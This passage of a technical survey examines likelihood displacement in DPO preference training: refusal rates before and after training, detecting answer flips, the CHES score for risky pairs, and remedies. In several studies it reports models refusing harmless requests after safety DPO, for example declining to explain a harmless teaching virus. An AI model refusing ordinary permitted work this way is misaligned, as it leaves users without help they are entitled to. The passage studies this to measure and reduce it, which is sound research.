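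The harm appeared instead on harmless prompts, where the models changed from helping to refusing. After DPO, for example, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching. Displacement need not be the cause, since training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can also make it refuse safe ones.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the same trade-off on a smaller scale. DPO raised the share of safe responses from 86% to 94% on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 92% to 81%.

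*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests the closest matches to the original models. It concerns malicious requests that are disguised as harmless ones and target models connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). DPO raised the refusal rate of Gemma-2-2B-IT from 32% to 45% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35% to 43%. These are direct successors of the two models whose refusals had collapsed in the SORRY-Bench experiment. A distilled DeepSeek model barely changed, from 14% to 15%. The gains were small, but none of the four models tested refused less after DPO.

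Refusals of harmful prompts did fall in part of the Arabic study. Zbib and colleagues first used SFT to bring their models to a refusal rate of about 90% or more on harmful prompts. They then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs that preferred a refusal to a harmful answer and 10,000 that preferred a helpful answer to a refusal on a harmless prompt. These are the refusal rates, in percent, for the four models with directly comparable results:

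| Model | Harmful prompts, before → after DPO | Harmless prompts, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8 → 86.1 | 22.6 → 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4 → 89.5 | 18.6 → 13.7 |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3 → 88.1 | 16.5 → 16.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8 → 96.2 | 22.0 → 31.3 |

The two Qwen models refused both kinds of prompt less often after training. The simplest explanation is that half the pairs trained them to refuse less, and this also affected their responses to harmful prompts. ALLaM is harder to explain, because it refused fewer harmful prompts but almost as many harmless ones as before. However, its refusals of harmful prompts fell by only four points, and the judge model's labels matched human labels on just 89% of the responses that people checked. I would not count any of these falls as clear evidence of displacement.

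A second version of the training replaced the pairs for harmless prompts with comparisons of two helpful answers. One Llama run then refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, and another, with nominally different data ordering, refused 29.5%. Every pair that involved a refusal now favoured it, which would by itself push the model towards refusing. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that the SORRY-Bench result can happen in reverse, with helpful answers losing probability to refusals. Each result also comes from a single run, and Zbib and colleagues did not control the order in which training actually used the data.

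The good results in these studies don't contradict Razin and colleagues, because pairing a safe response with an unsafe one trains the model directly against compliance. The risk they identified arises when a developer samples both responses from a model that already refuses reliably. If it refuses 95% of the time, at least 90% of the pairs will consist of two refusals. Developers who repeat sampling, labelling and training will get more of these pairs as the model refuses more reliably, unless they select against them.

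### Mathematics and other exact answers

When a refusal loses probability, that probability can move to many other acceptable refusals. Most mathematics problems have only one correct answer, so Razin and colleagues expect almost any displacement of probability from that answer to be harmful.

A correct solution can be written in many ways, and any particular text of 200 tokens has a tiny probability. The chosen solution can therefore lose probability to another correct derivation without harm. The loss matters only if the combined probability of all correct solutions falls. We can estimate this combined probability from accuracy on sampled solutions, but not from the log-probability of the chosen solution.

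*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain DPO brings only marginal benefits in mathematics. Xu, Mao and colleagues compared it with other methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of which had already undergone SFT on mathematics. Their method, which gives each step of a solution its own weight, consistently did better than plain DPO.

Xu and colleagues blame the rejection of whole solutions. A wrong solution often starts with several correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of these steps along with that of the mistake. Shared words in longer responses have a similar effect. But there was still a marginal gain, so these results don't show that displacement did harm.

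Other work has obtained gains from preference training on mathematics, usually with a modified method. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes improvements from adding a likelihood term for the chosen solution and from comparing single steps instead of whole solutions. It also lists as a limitation of DPO that the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one gains it. These results are consistent with the idea that displacement limits plain DPO in mathematics, but each modification also changes other things.

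A more recent experiment, on tasks with exact answers outside mathematics, suggests that monitoring the chosen response isn't enough. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term, and tested three tasks in eight runs. Accuracy hardly changed at extracting details from a filing (−0.55 points), but fell by 3.5 points at writing commands for software tools and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories.

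The chosen responses kept roughly their original probability in these runs, so this wasn't likelihood displacement by the usual definition. Over 96% of the margin's growth came from pushing down the rejected responses. Yet the correct category labels became about four times less likely per token. No preference pair covered the sorting task, and most chosen responses were long analyses rather than bare labels. Yuan doesn't attribute the damage to a single cause, and there was no run without the SFT term for comparison.

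Yuan also cites Pollanen (2026), whose work is closer to mathematical reasoning. In a Llama model trained with different values of $\beta$, larger margins correlated with worse performance on logic tasks (−0.91). Since $\beta$ also affects how far the whole model moves from its reference model, the correlation doesn't show that the larger margins themselves caused the decline.

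## How can a flip be detected?

The curves that developers usually watch during preference training don't show a flip, because they measure only the preference pair and a flip raises the probability of answers outside it.

### What the usual curves leave out

The loss and the margin can be identical in a good run and in a flip, as endings A and B of the three-token example showed. Accuracy on pairs can't distinguish the two either. It is the share of pairs on which the model favours the chosen response, usually by more than the reference model does, so it only measures whether each margin has grown. In the Persona runs, the loss fell at every step, so Razin and colleagues would have measured 100% accuracy on the training pair throughout, even at the height of OLMo's flip. Accuracy on held-out pairs has the same limitation.

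A developer can also plot the log-probability of the chosen response, often as a "chosen reward", which is $\beta$ times the change in that log-probability since the start of training. The plot shows whether that exact response has become more or less likely, but not which other responses have become more likely.

Cho and colleagues recorded the log of the pair's total probability, $\ln\big(\pi(y^+ \mid x) + \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$, while training a small Qwen model. It gradually declined under DPO, so probability was leaving the pair. For one-token answers, such a decline is a useful warning sign. In the three-token example, the pair's total stays at 0.90 in ending A and falls to 0.09 in ending B. But it would fall just as far if the third token were "no" instead of "Yes", so the fall alone doesn't show a flip. The total is much less useful for long responses. If both log-probabilities are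 around −100, the pair's total probability is less than $10^{-43}$, and almost all the probability was outside the pair before training began.

### Log-probabilities in the refusal runs

A large fall in the chosen log-probability isn't itself a sign of a flip. For the SORRY-Bench experiment, Razin and colleagues report the mean change in the log-probability of the chosen responses, averaged over three runs:

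| Training data and loss | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO | Refusals under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 | fell |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 | rose |
| All pairs, with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 | did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 | did not fall |

The filtered runs used only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar representations in the model. Training on these pairs made the chosen responses far less likely, but it increased refusals more than adding the SFT term did, which made the chosen responses more likely. Someone who compared the two remedies by chosen log-probability would therefore pick the one that increased refusals less.

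No threshold would work either. The change for Gemma on filtered pairs (−45.7) is almost the same as the change for Llama on all pairs (−48.1), although refusals rose in the first case and fell by 41 points in the second. The Llama figure also has a standard deviation of 22.1 across the three runs, so a single harmful run could easily show a change as small as a filtered run does. The comparison between rows is rough, because only about 18 pairs passed the filter and the filtered figures may cover only those.

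A fall of 45.7 in a refusal's log-probability doesn't show that the model has stopped refusing, because a preference for different wording could cause it. The fall makes the text about $7 \times 10^{19}$ times less likely, but a 60-token refusal falls that far if each token becomes, on average, a little less than half as likely.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and built preference data from five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out the model's most likely answer. Training made that answer more likely, along with the chosen ones, but a plot of only the chosen and rejected responses would have looked perfect.

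### Looking outside the pair

The most direct approach is to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after training and list the tokens that gained most. This doesn't require guessing in advance which tokens will gain. Razin and colleagues found "Something" and "_certain" this way. However, the comparison covers only one position in the response. If "I" becomes more likely as the first token, the model may go on to refuse or to comply.

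A short list can also mislead. Razin and colleagues published only the top three tokens per run, which hides a token in fourth place and many small gains that add up. The average gains listed for OLMo at step 5 sum to 1.19, but the gains within one run cannot sum to more than 1, so each average must cover only the runs in which that token made the list.

For longer answers, one can write a fixed set of probe responses and score them throughout training. Ren and Sutherland did this every 25 updates, and their probes included ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses. Under DPO, the probability of the rephrased chosen responses fell faster than that of the original chosen responses, but more slowly than that of the rephrased rejected ones. Since all of these probabilities fell, the differences between groups were more informative than the direction of any one curve.

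Their set had no group of opposites, which a test for flips needs. With such a group, one can track

$$D = \text{mean } \ln \pi(\text{opposites}) - \text{mean } \ln \pi(\text{paraphrases of the chosen response})$$

A rise in $D$ means that the opposites are becoming more probable relative to the paraphrases. The two groups should be of similar length, because longer texts have larger changes in log-probability. The same person or model should also write both. When Ren and Sutherland measured how SFT on one response affected others, the model treated all ChatGPT's responses as very similar, whatever they meant. If people wrote the opposites and ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, $D$ could mostly measure differences in style.

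Probes cover only the responses that someone thought to include. The multiplication example suggests that the set should include the answer the model was most likely to give before training, even if that answer is wrong. $D$ can also rise while both groups remain too unlikely for any user to see.

Sampling avoids that problem because it measures what the model writes. A human or automated judge sorts the sampled answers into those with the same meaning as the chosen response, those with the opposite meaning, and others. The third category keeps confused replies from being counted as flips. Razin and colleagues' judge used only two labels, refusal and non-refusal, so a confused reply counted the same as full compliance.

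Sampling can easily miss rare flips. If none of 300 independent samples has the opposite meaning, the true rate could still be about 1%. A sampling temperature below 1 also distorts the measured rates, because it makes likely tokens even more likely. Razin and colleagues measured refusals at a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, for a choice between two one-token answers, a fall from 0.70 to 0.40 in the model's own probability would appear as a fall from 0.77 to 0.36. A temperature of 1 avoids this distortion. If judges make different mistakes before and after training, that difference can also look like an effect of the training.

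### Dips, checkpoints and spellings

Let $p_t$ be the probability of an answer after $t$ updates, and let training end after $T$ updates. Two summaries of a run are

$$\text{net change} = p_T - p_0, \qquad \text{largest dip} = \max_{s<t}\,(p_s - p_t).$$

The definition of displacement uses the net change in log-probability, while the headline Persona figures use the largest dip. Almost any fluctuation produces a dip, so averaging dips over runs shows a decrease even when the log-probability has no trend.

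A decline in the chosen reward during training is easy to mistake for a net fall in the probability of the chosen responses. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that under DPO the chosen reward first rose, then declined markedly after step 1,000 and ended at about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. The study calls this likelihood displacement. But if it measures rewards against the reference model in the usual way, the positive final reward means that the chosen responses were still more likely than at the start of training.

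The timing of the checkpoints matters just as much. OLMo's flip was large at step 5 and gone by step 25, so measuring every 25 updates, as in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, would have missed it. The refusal runs lasted only about a dozen updates. It makes sense to measure after each of the first few updates and less often later. Users get only the checkpoint that the developer releases, which may come from early in training.

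Averages over a dataset can hide differences in how probabilities change from pair to pair. In one experiment by Pipano and colleagues, 35.57% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it through the fourth, while the rest rose or levelled off at some point. Plotting a curve for each pair, or at least a histogram at each checkpoint, would show these differences.

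For short answers, the result can depend most on which spellings are counted. If we weight each listed gain for OLMo at step 5 by the number of runs it covers, "Yes", "_Yes" and "_yes" gained about 0.66 in total, while "Yes" alone gained 0.40. Tracking only exact tokens would understate this early flip. It would also make the later, harmless shift from "No" to its other spellings look like a failure to learn.

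*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also groups several answers, but it averages their scores before normalisation. With six base models, this usually changed accuracy on negated prompts by no more than about six points compared with using one pair of tokens. Averaging scores is a reasonable check on that kind of result, but it doesn't measure total probability. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "_Yes" has 0.000006, their total is about 0.6, but averaging their scores is like giving each a probability of about 0.002.

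### A protocol for yes/no questions

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of affirmative tokens, such as "Yes", "yes", "_Yes", "Yeah" and "Sure", and $\mathcal{N}$ the set of negative ones, such as "No", "_no", "Never" and "Nope". For a question $x$, define

$$P_{\text{yes}}(x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{A}} \pi(z \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{no}}(x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}} \pi(z \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{other}}(x) = 1 - P_{\text{yes}}(x) - P_{\text{no}}(x).$$

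"Never" belongs in $\mathcal{N}$ even when it is the rejected response. A shift from "Never" to "No" then leaves $P_{\text{no}}$ unchanged, while a flip moves probability from $P_{\text{no}}$ to $P_{\text{yes}}$. Hedges such as "Maybe" go into $P_{\text{other}}$. A workable test could be as follows:

1. Choose questions with known answers, half "yes" and half "no". Include some from the training data and some that are new to the model.
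2. Fix both token sets before training.
3. Record the three totals before training, after each of the first ten updates and then at wider intervals.
4. Ask every question in a negated form too.
5. Sample full answers before training, at the checkpoint where the wrong total is highest and at the end, and have a judge sort them without knowing which checkpoint they came from.

The last step is needed because the first token can be ambiguous. An answer that begins with "Yes" may go on to disagree. In two of the Llama runs that trained the model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the tokens that gained the most probability included the letter "N", which could begin "No", "Never" or something else.

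The negated question helps to distinguish a reversed answer from a habit of saying "yes". Let $a(x) = P_{\text{yes}}(x) / (P_{\text{yes}}(x) + P_{\text{no}}(x))$, and let $\bar{x}$ be the negated question. A consistent model has $a(x) + a(\bar{x}) = 1$, so

$$b = a(x) + a(\bar{x}) - 1$$

measures its lean towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative) regardless of the question. Here are three possible results for a question whose correct answer is "no":

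| Model | $a(x)$ | $a(\bar{x})$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After training, answer reversed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After training, habit of saying "yes" | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.8 |

A model that has completely reversed its answer is still consistent under negation, so checking for consistency can't replace comparing the answer with the correct one. Razin and colleagues didn't ask negated questions, so we don't know which of the two patterns OLMo's flip would have followed.

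The wording of the negation needs care. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes/no prompts. Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning but different forms of negation, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". A question that begins "Is it not…?" can also seem to invite agreement. "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?" make a more neutral pair, and using several wordings is safer than relying on one pair.

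Hasan and colleagues measure a model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, then report the lower figure. This exposes models that favor one answer regardless of the question. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on a balanced test but zero by this measure. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

Models often answer inconsistently even without recent training to prefer "No" over "Never", so only a change from the model's own baseline can count as evidence of a flip. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) also found inconsistency on open questions. When a question was negated, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had first answered correctly.

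Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If this also holds for yes/no questions, successful training towards "No" could make a model say "No" to the negated question as well. This would make the model less consistent without any flip, but it would also make $b$ negative, whereas a habit of saying "yes" would make $b$ positive.

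## Which preference pairs lower the probability of the preferred answer?

Developers have to run the training before they can catch a flip during it. Razin and colleagues derived a score meant to identify, before training, which preference pairs would make their own chosen responses less likely. The score is based on their theory of why chosen responses become less likely, and computing it takes a single pass of the model over the data.

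### The CHES score

For responses longer than one token, the theory has to include the hidden embeddings at later positions. As in Theorem 7, the model predicts the $i$th token of the chosen response from $h^+_i$ and the $j$th token of the rejected one from $h^-_j$. If the two responses start with different tokens, Theorem 3 (Theorem 6 in its full form) gives the rate of change of the chosen log-probability under training on this pair alone:

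$$c\,\Big[\,u - \sum_{i,j} a^-_{ij}\langle h^+_i, h^-_j\rangle + \sum_{i,j} a^+_{ij}\langle h^+_i, h^+_j\rangle\Big]$$

Here $u$ collects the terms that involve unembeddings, and the coefficients $a$ are of the same kind as those in Theorem 7.

Razin and colleagues simplify this by dropping $u$ and setting every coefficient to one. Each double sum then becomes an inner product of two single sums. With $H^+ = \sum_i h^+_i$ and $H^- = \sum_j h^-_j$, the bracket shrinks to $\|H^+\|^2 - \langle H^+, H^-\rangle$. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so that a high score predicts a fall:

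$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients, under which the chosen response becomes less likely when $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ is larger than $\|g_+\|^2$. It replaces the gradients with the summed hidden embeddings, which take much less compute.

Long responses have long sums, so there is also a length-normalised version, which uses the average hidden embeddings $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$:

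$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \langle \bar h^+, \bar h^-\rangle - \|\bar h^+\|^2$$

Suppose a chosen response has two tokens and $H^+ = (2, 2)$, so its average is $(1, 1)$. Three possible rejected responses then score as follows:

| Rejected response | $H^-$ | CHES | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, different direction | (2, −2) | −8 | −2 |
| 2 tokens, similar direction | (3, 4) | +6 | +1.5 |
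| 4 tokens, different direction | (7, −1) | +4 | −0.5 |

The last response points in a rather different direction from the chosen one, but its length alone gives it a positive raw score.

"Similarity" is a loose name for this quantity, because a response paired with itself scores zero, and the score is positive only when $H^-$ extends further than $H^+$ in the direction of $H^+$. The score also depends on which response is labeled as chosen. The scores before and after swapping the chosen and rejected responses add up to $-\|H^+ - H^-\|^2$, so a pair with a positive score always has a negative score after the swap.

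When each answer is a single token, both sums equal the prompt's hidden embedding, so the score is zero whatever the tokens are. The score is therefore the same for preferring "No" over "Never" as for preferring "Yes" over "No". In the theory, these pairs differ because of their tokens' unembeddings, which the score doesn't include.

Setting the coefficients to one is a drastic simplification. Only about 69% of them were positive on average, so almost a third may have had the wrong sign. Their sizes also vary widely. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens at each of two positions, and both responses continue with the same token. The coefficient is 0.5 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5 at both positions, but 0.0002 if the probability was 0.99 at both. The score therefore counts predictable tokens as heavily as surprising ones, although the predictable ones hardly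 matter in the theorem. Experiments are needed to show whether the score works despite this.

### Does the score predict the fall?

Razin and colleagues tested it on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human preferences in AlpacaFarm, using the same three base models as the Persona experiments. They scored every pair and formed five groups of 512: the lowest scores, the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each group with DPO for one epoch, or 16 updates, and measured how the log-probability of that group's chosen responses changed. Each result is an average over three runs.

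On UltraFeedback, the score ranked the groups perfectly for every model tested. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen responses became more probable. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO training.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity, edit distance relative to length and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure picked out the pairs that lowered the preferred answer's probability.

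The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on an 11-billion-parameter Polish language model, still says that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses especially when the edit distance between the two responses is very small. That can be true of datasets of lightly edited texts, but edit distance is a poor predictor in UltraFeedback, where different models wrote the responses.

The experiment supports using the score to rank groups of pairs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single pair. Theorem 3 covers training on one pair, while each group contains 512 pairs that also influence one another. These interactions may cause some of the fall in the preferred answers' probability in the high-scoring groups, as they may also have in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A score computed separately for each pair can't measure them. Adding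 a few high-scoring pairs to an otherwise harmless dataset and tracking only those pairs could test this explanation.

### How much of the score is length?

In UltraFeedback, the rejected response tends to be longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the hidden embeddings, which mostly point in roughly the same direction whatever the response. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive.

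An extreme case shows the consequence. If every inner product were exactly 1, a chosen response of $n_+$ tokens and a rejected one of $n_-$ tokens would have the score

$$\text{CHES} = n_+(n_- - n_+),$$

which depends on nothing but length. One of Llama's ten highest-scoring pairs has a chosen response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425, for which this formula gives about 45,000. In one of its ten lowest, the chosen response is a crab bisque recipe of 508 tokens, and the rejected one is a 16-token placeholder with no recipe in it. The formula gives about −250,000.

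The high-scoring example is a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The chosen response works out the correct answer, $32, and the rejected one sets up a series of meaningless proportions, so the two texts are clearly not near-duplicates. *DPO-Shift* also attributes displacement to similar responses, but it uses "similar" for a quite different kind of pair. In its example, "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred over "Dan got coke out of the cooler".

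Length also complicates the comparison with the other two measures. Dividing edit distance by length removes most of the information about length, and the inner product of two last embeddings doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The raw CHES score may have predicted better partly because it was the only one of the three that could reflect length. The comparison lacks a control that sorts the pairs by $n_+(n_- - n_+)$ and trains on the same five percentiles. If that ranking predicted the drop in probability as well as CHES did, the hidden embeddings would be adding little.

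Length could still be a real cause of the drop in the chosen response's probability. A longer rejected response usually has a larger gradient, because training pushes down the probability of more tokens, and a small update can lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. If length does contribute in this way, the raw score should include it, and normalising removes useful information.

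The evidence for the normalised version comes from the refusal runs in which Razin and colleagues used it to filter the pairs. Refusals rose in those runs, but the chosen responses still became far less likely, whereas on UltraFeedback they had become more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Normalisation may not be the cause, because the learning rate was fifty times higher in the refusal runs, but a low score evidently doesn't guarantee that the chosen response will become more likely.

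### Why two refusals score high

Normalisation matters for refusals because they are often short, while a compliant answer can run to hundreds of tokens. With the raw score, a pair that prefers a short refusal to a long harmful answer could rank among the riskiest in the dataset, even though it is the kind of comparison a developer wants.

Averages give a more sensible ranking. Two refusals of the same request probably have similar average embeddings, so $\langle \bar h^+, \bar h^-\rangle$ is close to $\|\bar h^+\|^2$ and the score is near zero. A refusal and a compliant answer should have a smaller inner product, which makes the score clearly negative. When Razin and colleagues ranked the training pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than mixed pairs.

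The score produces this ranking without labels for refusals. But someone who has such labels could find the same pairs by looking for two responses with the same label. The score would be more valuable for data without such labels, where it has been tested less.

### A fall is not a flip

The CHES formula compares the chosen response with the rejected one to predict how the chosen response's probability will change. It includes no term for any other response, so two pairs could have the same score even if the lost probability goes to a paraphrase in one case and to the opposite answer in the other.

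Sometimes the probability goes to a token that is neither similar nor opposite to anything in the data. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained 17 base models to rank lists of four responses to driving situations, using a loss based on the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. Afterwards, 14 of the models repeated a single token or cycled through forms of one word. Llama-2-7B learned to put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but it answered almost everything with "textt", a fragment that had ranked low in probability in the base model. This token gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

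Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the hidden embeddings that was nearly the same at every position in both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift by itself lowered the log-probabilities of both responses by 15 to 65 per token but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 in an average list, so it barely affected the loss. Adding the shift to the hidden embeddings of an untrained base model made that model collapse too, while random shifts of the same size did not.

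Training can go wrong even when the probability of the chosen response doesn't fall. In Gemma-2-9B, the log-probability of the chosen response rose slightly, but most of the sampled answers still cycled through forms of "crash". Someone who could predict this log-probability perfectly would still not have foreseen the failure.

These runs were harsher than normal practice. With standard DPO, the same kind of shift appeared, but the models kept writing normally even after three times the usual amount of training. *ECHO* shows that a lost answer and a reversed answer are separate outcomes that need separate predictors, but it doesn't show that ordinary preference training ends in gibberish.

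### Are close pairs worth keeping?

If training on pairs of similar responses lowers the probability of the preferred answer, an obvious fix is to remove those pairs. Recommendations in research from 2025 and 2026 are mixed, partly because "similar" can mean that two responses have close quality ratings, close probabilities or close embeddings, and a pair can be close on one measure but not another. For example, a polite refusal and a harmful answer might be equally probable, and two nearly identical sentences might get very different ratings if one contains a factual error.

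In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suspect that displacement is the cause. But labels are also more likely to be wrong when the gap is small, and wrong labels would hurt the model even without displacement.

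They then used the 7,387 closest pairs for SFT on the chosen response and applied DPO only to the pairs with larger gaps, from the widest to the narrowest. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO, and was also higher than when they discarded the close pairs. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, the method scored lower than plain DPO, at 16.6% against 20.4%. The method was sensitive to the cutoff, and the adjusted win rate fell to 3.8% when about half of the pairs went to SFT.

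SFT does not use the rejected response, so this gain is little evidence of the value of the comparison. It suggests that the chosen responses in close pairs are worth learning from. Two other papers support this. *AIR* (2025) found that pairs rated 9 and 7 were more useful than pairs rated 3 and 1, although the gap is the same. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot directly make an excellent response more likely if the data contains nothing like it.

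*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* offers better evidence that the comparison itself has value. It counts a pair as close if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. After DPO on the remaining pairs, the method makes small random changes to the model's output layer and tests whether each one makes the chosen responses in close pairs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It then moves the weights in the direction that these tests favour. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

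| Model | DPO on all pairs | Close pairs dropped | Close pairs used for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Dropping the close pairs made almost no difference, so they were neither very harmful nor very useful under DPO. Using them for comparisons helped all four models, though the Arena-Hard score of Mistral-7B Instruct fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The method changes only the output layer and keeps the hidden embeddings fixed, which prevents the movement that, according to the theory, causes displacement in the simplest case.

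Other findings conflict on whether close pairs belong in DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt and paired them by reward. The model learned little from pairs with a small reward gap, but no type of pair left it worse than it was after SFT. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that choosing difficult pairs produced better models, where difficulty depends on the gap in the log-ratios that DPO compares. Both studies measure general answer quality, and an average win rate could easily miss a reversal on a small class of prompts such as dangerous requests.

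Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would help with ordinary instructions. They note that displacement may often be benign there, in which case deleting pairs could do more harm than good. A fair test would compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on a random subset of the same size, because filtering also reduces the amount of training data.

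## What prevents flips?

Most remedies for displacement aim to keep the chosen response likely, which is easier to measure than a flip but isn't the same as preventing one. Only the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues compared several remedies by whether the model switched to the opposite kind of answer. Researchers have judged most other remedies by the chosen response's probability and by benchmark scores.

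### Training on different pairs

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of each model's pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which measure how similarly the model represents the two responses. DPO on all pairs had cut the refusal rate by 26 percentage points in Gemma and 41 in Llama, but after DPO on the filtered pairs, both models refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more than that, refusals fell again.

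The filter also shortened training. With 32 pairs per update, an epoch on the full dataset takes about a dozen updates, while an epoch on the 18 or so pairs that passed the filter takes only one. Even when the filter keeps 15% of the pairs, an epoch takes only about two updates. The filtered models may therefore have kept refusing partly because they trained so briefly. Short training doesn't easily explain why refusals rose, so the choice of pairs probably mattered too. A control trained on 18 random pairs would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

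Most pairs with low scores contain one refusal and one compliant answer. By the rough estimate given earlier, at most 9% of Llama's pairs were mixed in this way, so at least two fifths of the 15% that the filter kept must have been pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. Refusals still didn't fall, so a safe dataset may not have to exclude such pairs completely.

Discarding 95% of the data is practical when the model writes its own responses. To get 370 filtered pairs, a developer would need to sample about 14,800 responses and label them automatically. Using human comparisons would be much more expensive. The filter also becomes less useful as the model improves. If a model refuses 99% of unsafe requests, even the best-scoring 5% of its pairs would mostly contain two refusals.

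One way around this is to take responses from other models. Razin and colleagues used human-labelled pairs from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal and a compliant answer written by various models. Only 15 of the 450 prompts lacked suitable responses. Training on these pairs didn't reduce refusals, though the lower learning rate may have helped. The later safety studies support this kind of data more strongly, because DPO on safe and unsafe answers made eight newer models much safer, but the models also refused more harmless requests.

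### Adding an SFT term

Another option is to keep all the pairs and add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$$

The coefficient $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the term. Proposition 1 of Razin and colleagues gives its effect when a model trains on a single pair. With $g_+$ and $g_-$ again standing for the gradients of the two log-probabilities,

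$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) = c\,\big(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big) + \lambda\,\|g_+\|^2.$$

The first part is the effect of DPO, which can be negative. The second part comes from the SFT term, which moves the parameters along $g_+$, the direction that raises the chosen log-probability fastest. The second part is therefore a squared length and can't be negative.

The term also affects the rejected response, by $\lambda\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$. If the two responses have similar gradients, it raises both. Take the earlier example with $g_+ = (1, 0)$ and $g_- = (2, 1)$, and let $\beta = 0.1$, so that $c$ starts at 0.05. The initial rates of change are:

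| $\lambda$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 0.06 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.06$, the chosen response gains probability and the model still learns the comparison, but with $\lambda = 0.10$, both responses gain probability equally fast and the model learns nothing about which is better. The best $\lambda$ depends on the pair, so one value for a whole dataset is a compromise. The balance also shifts during training, since $c$ shrinks as the margin grows while $\lambda$ stays fixed.

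In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT term stopped refusals from falling, but they rose less than they did with filtering. Razin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and for each model used the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Choosing the coefficient by refusal rate favored the SFT term in this comparison. But Gemma's best coefficient was the largest one tried, so a larger one might have done better.

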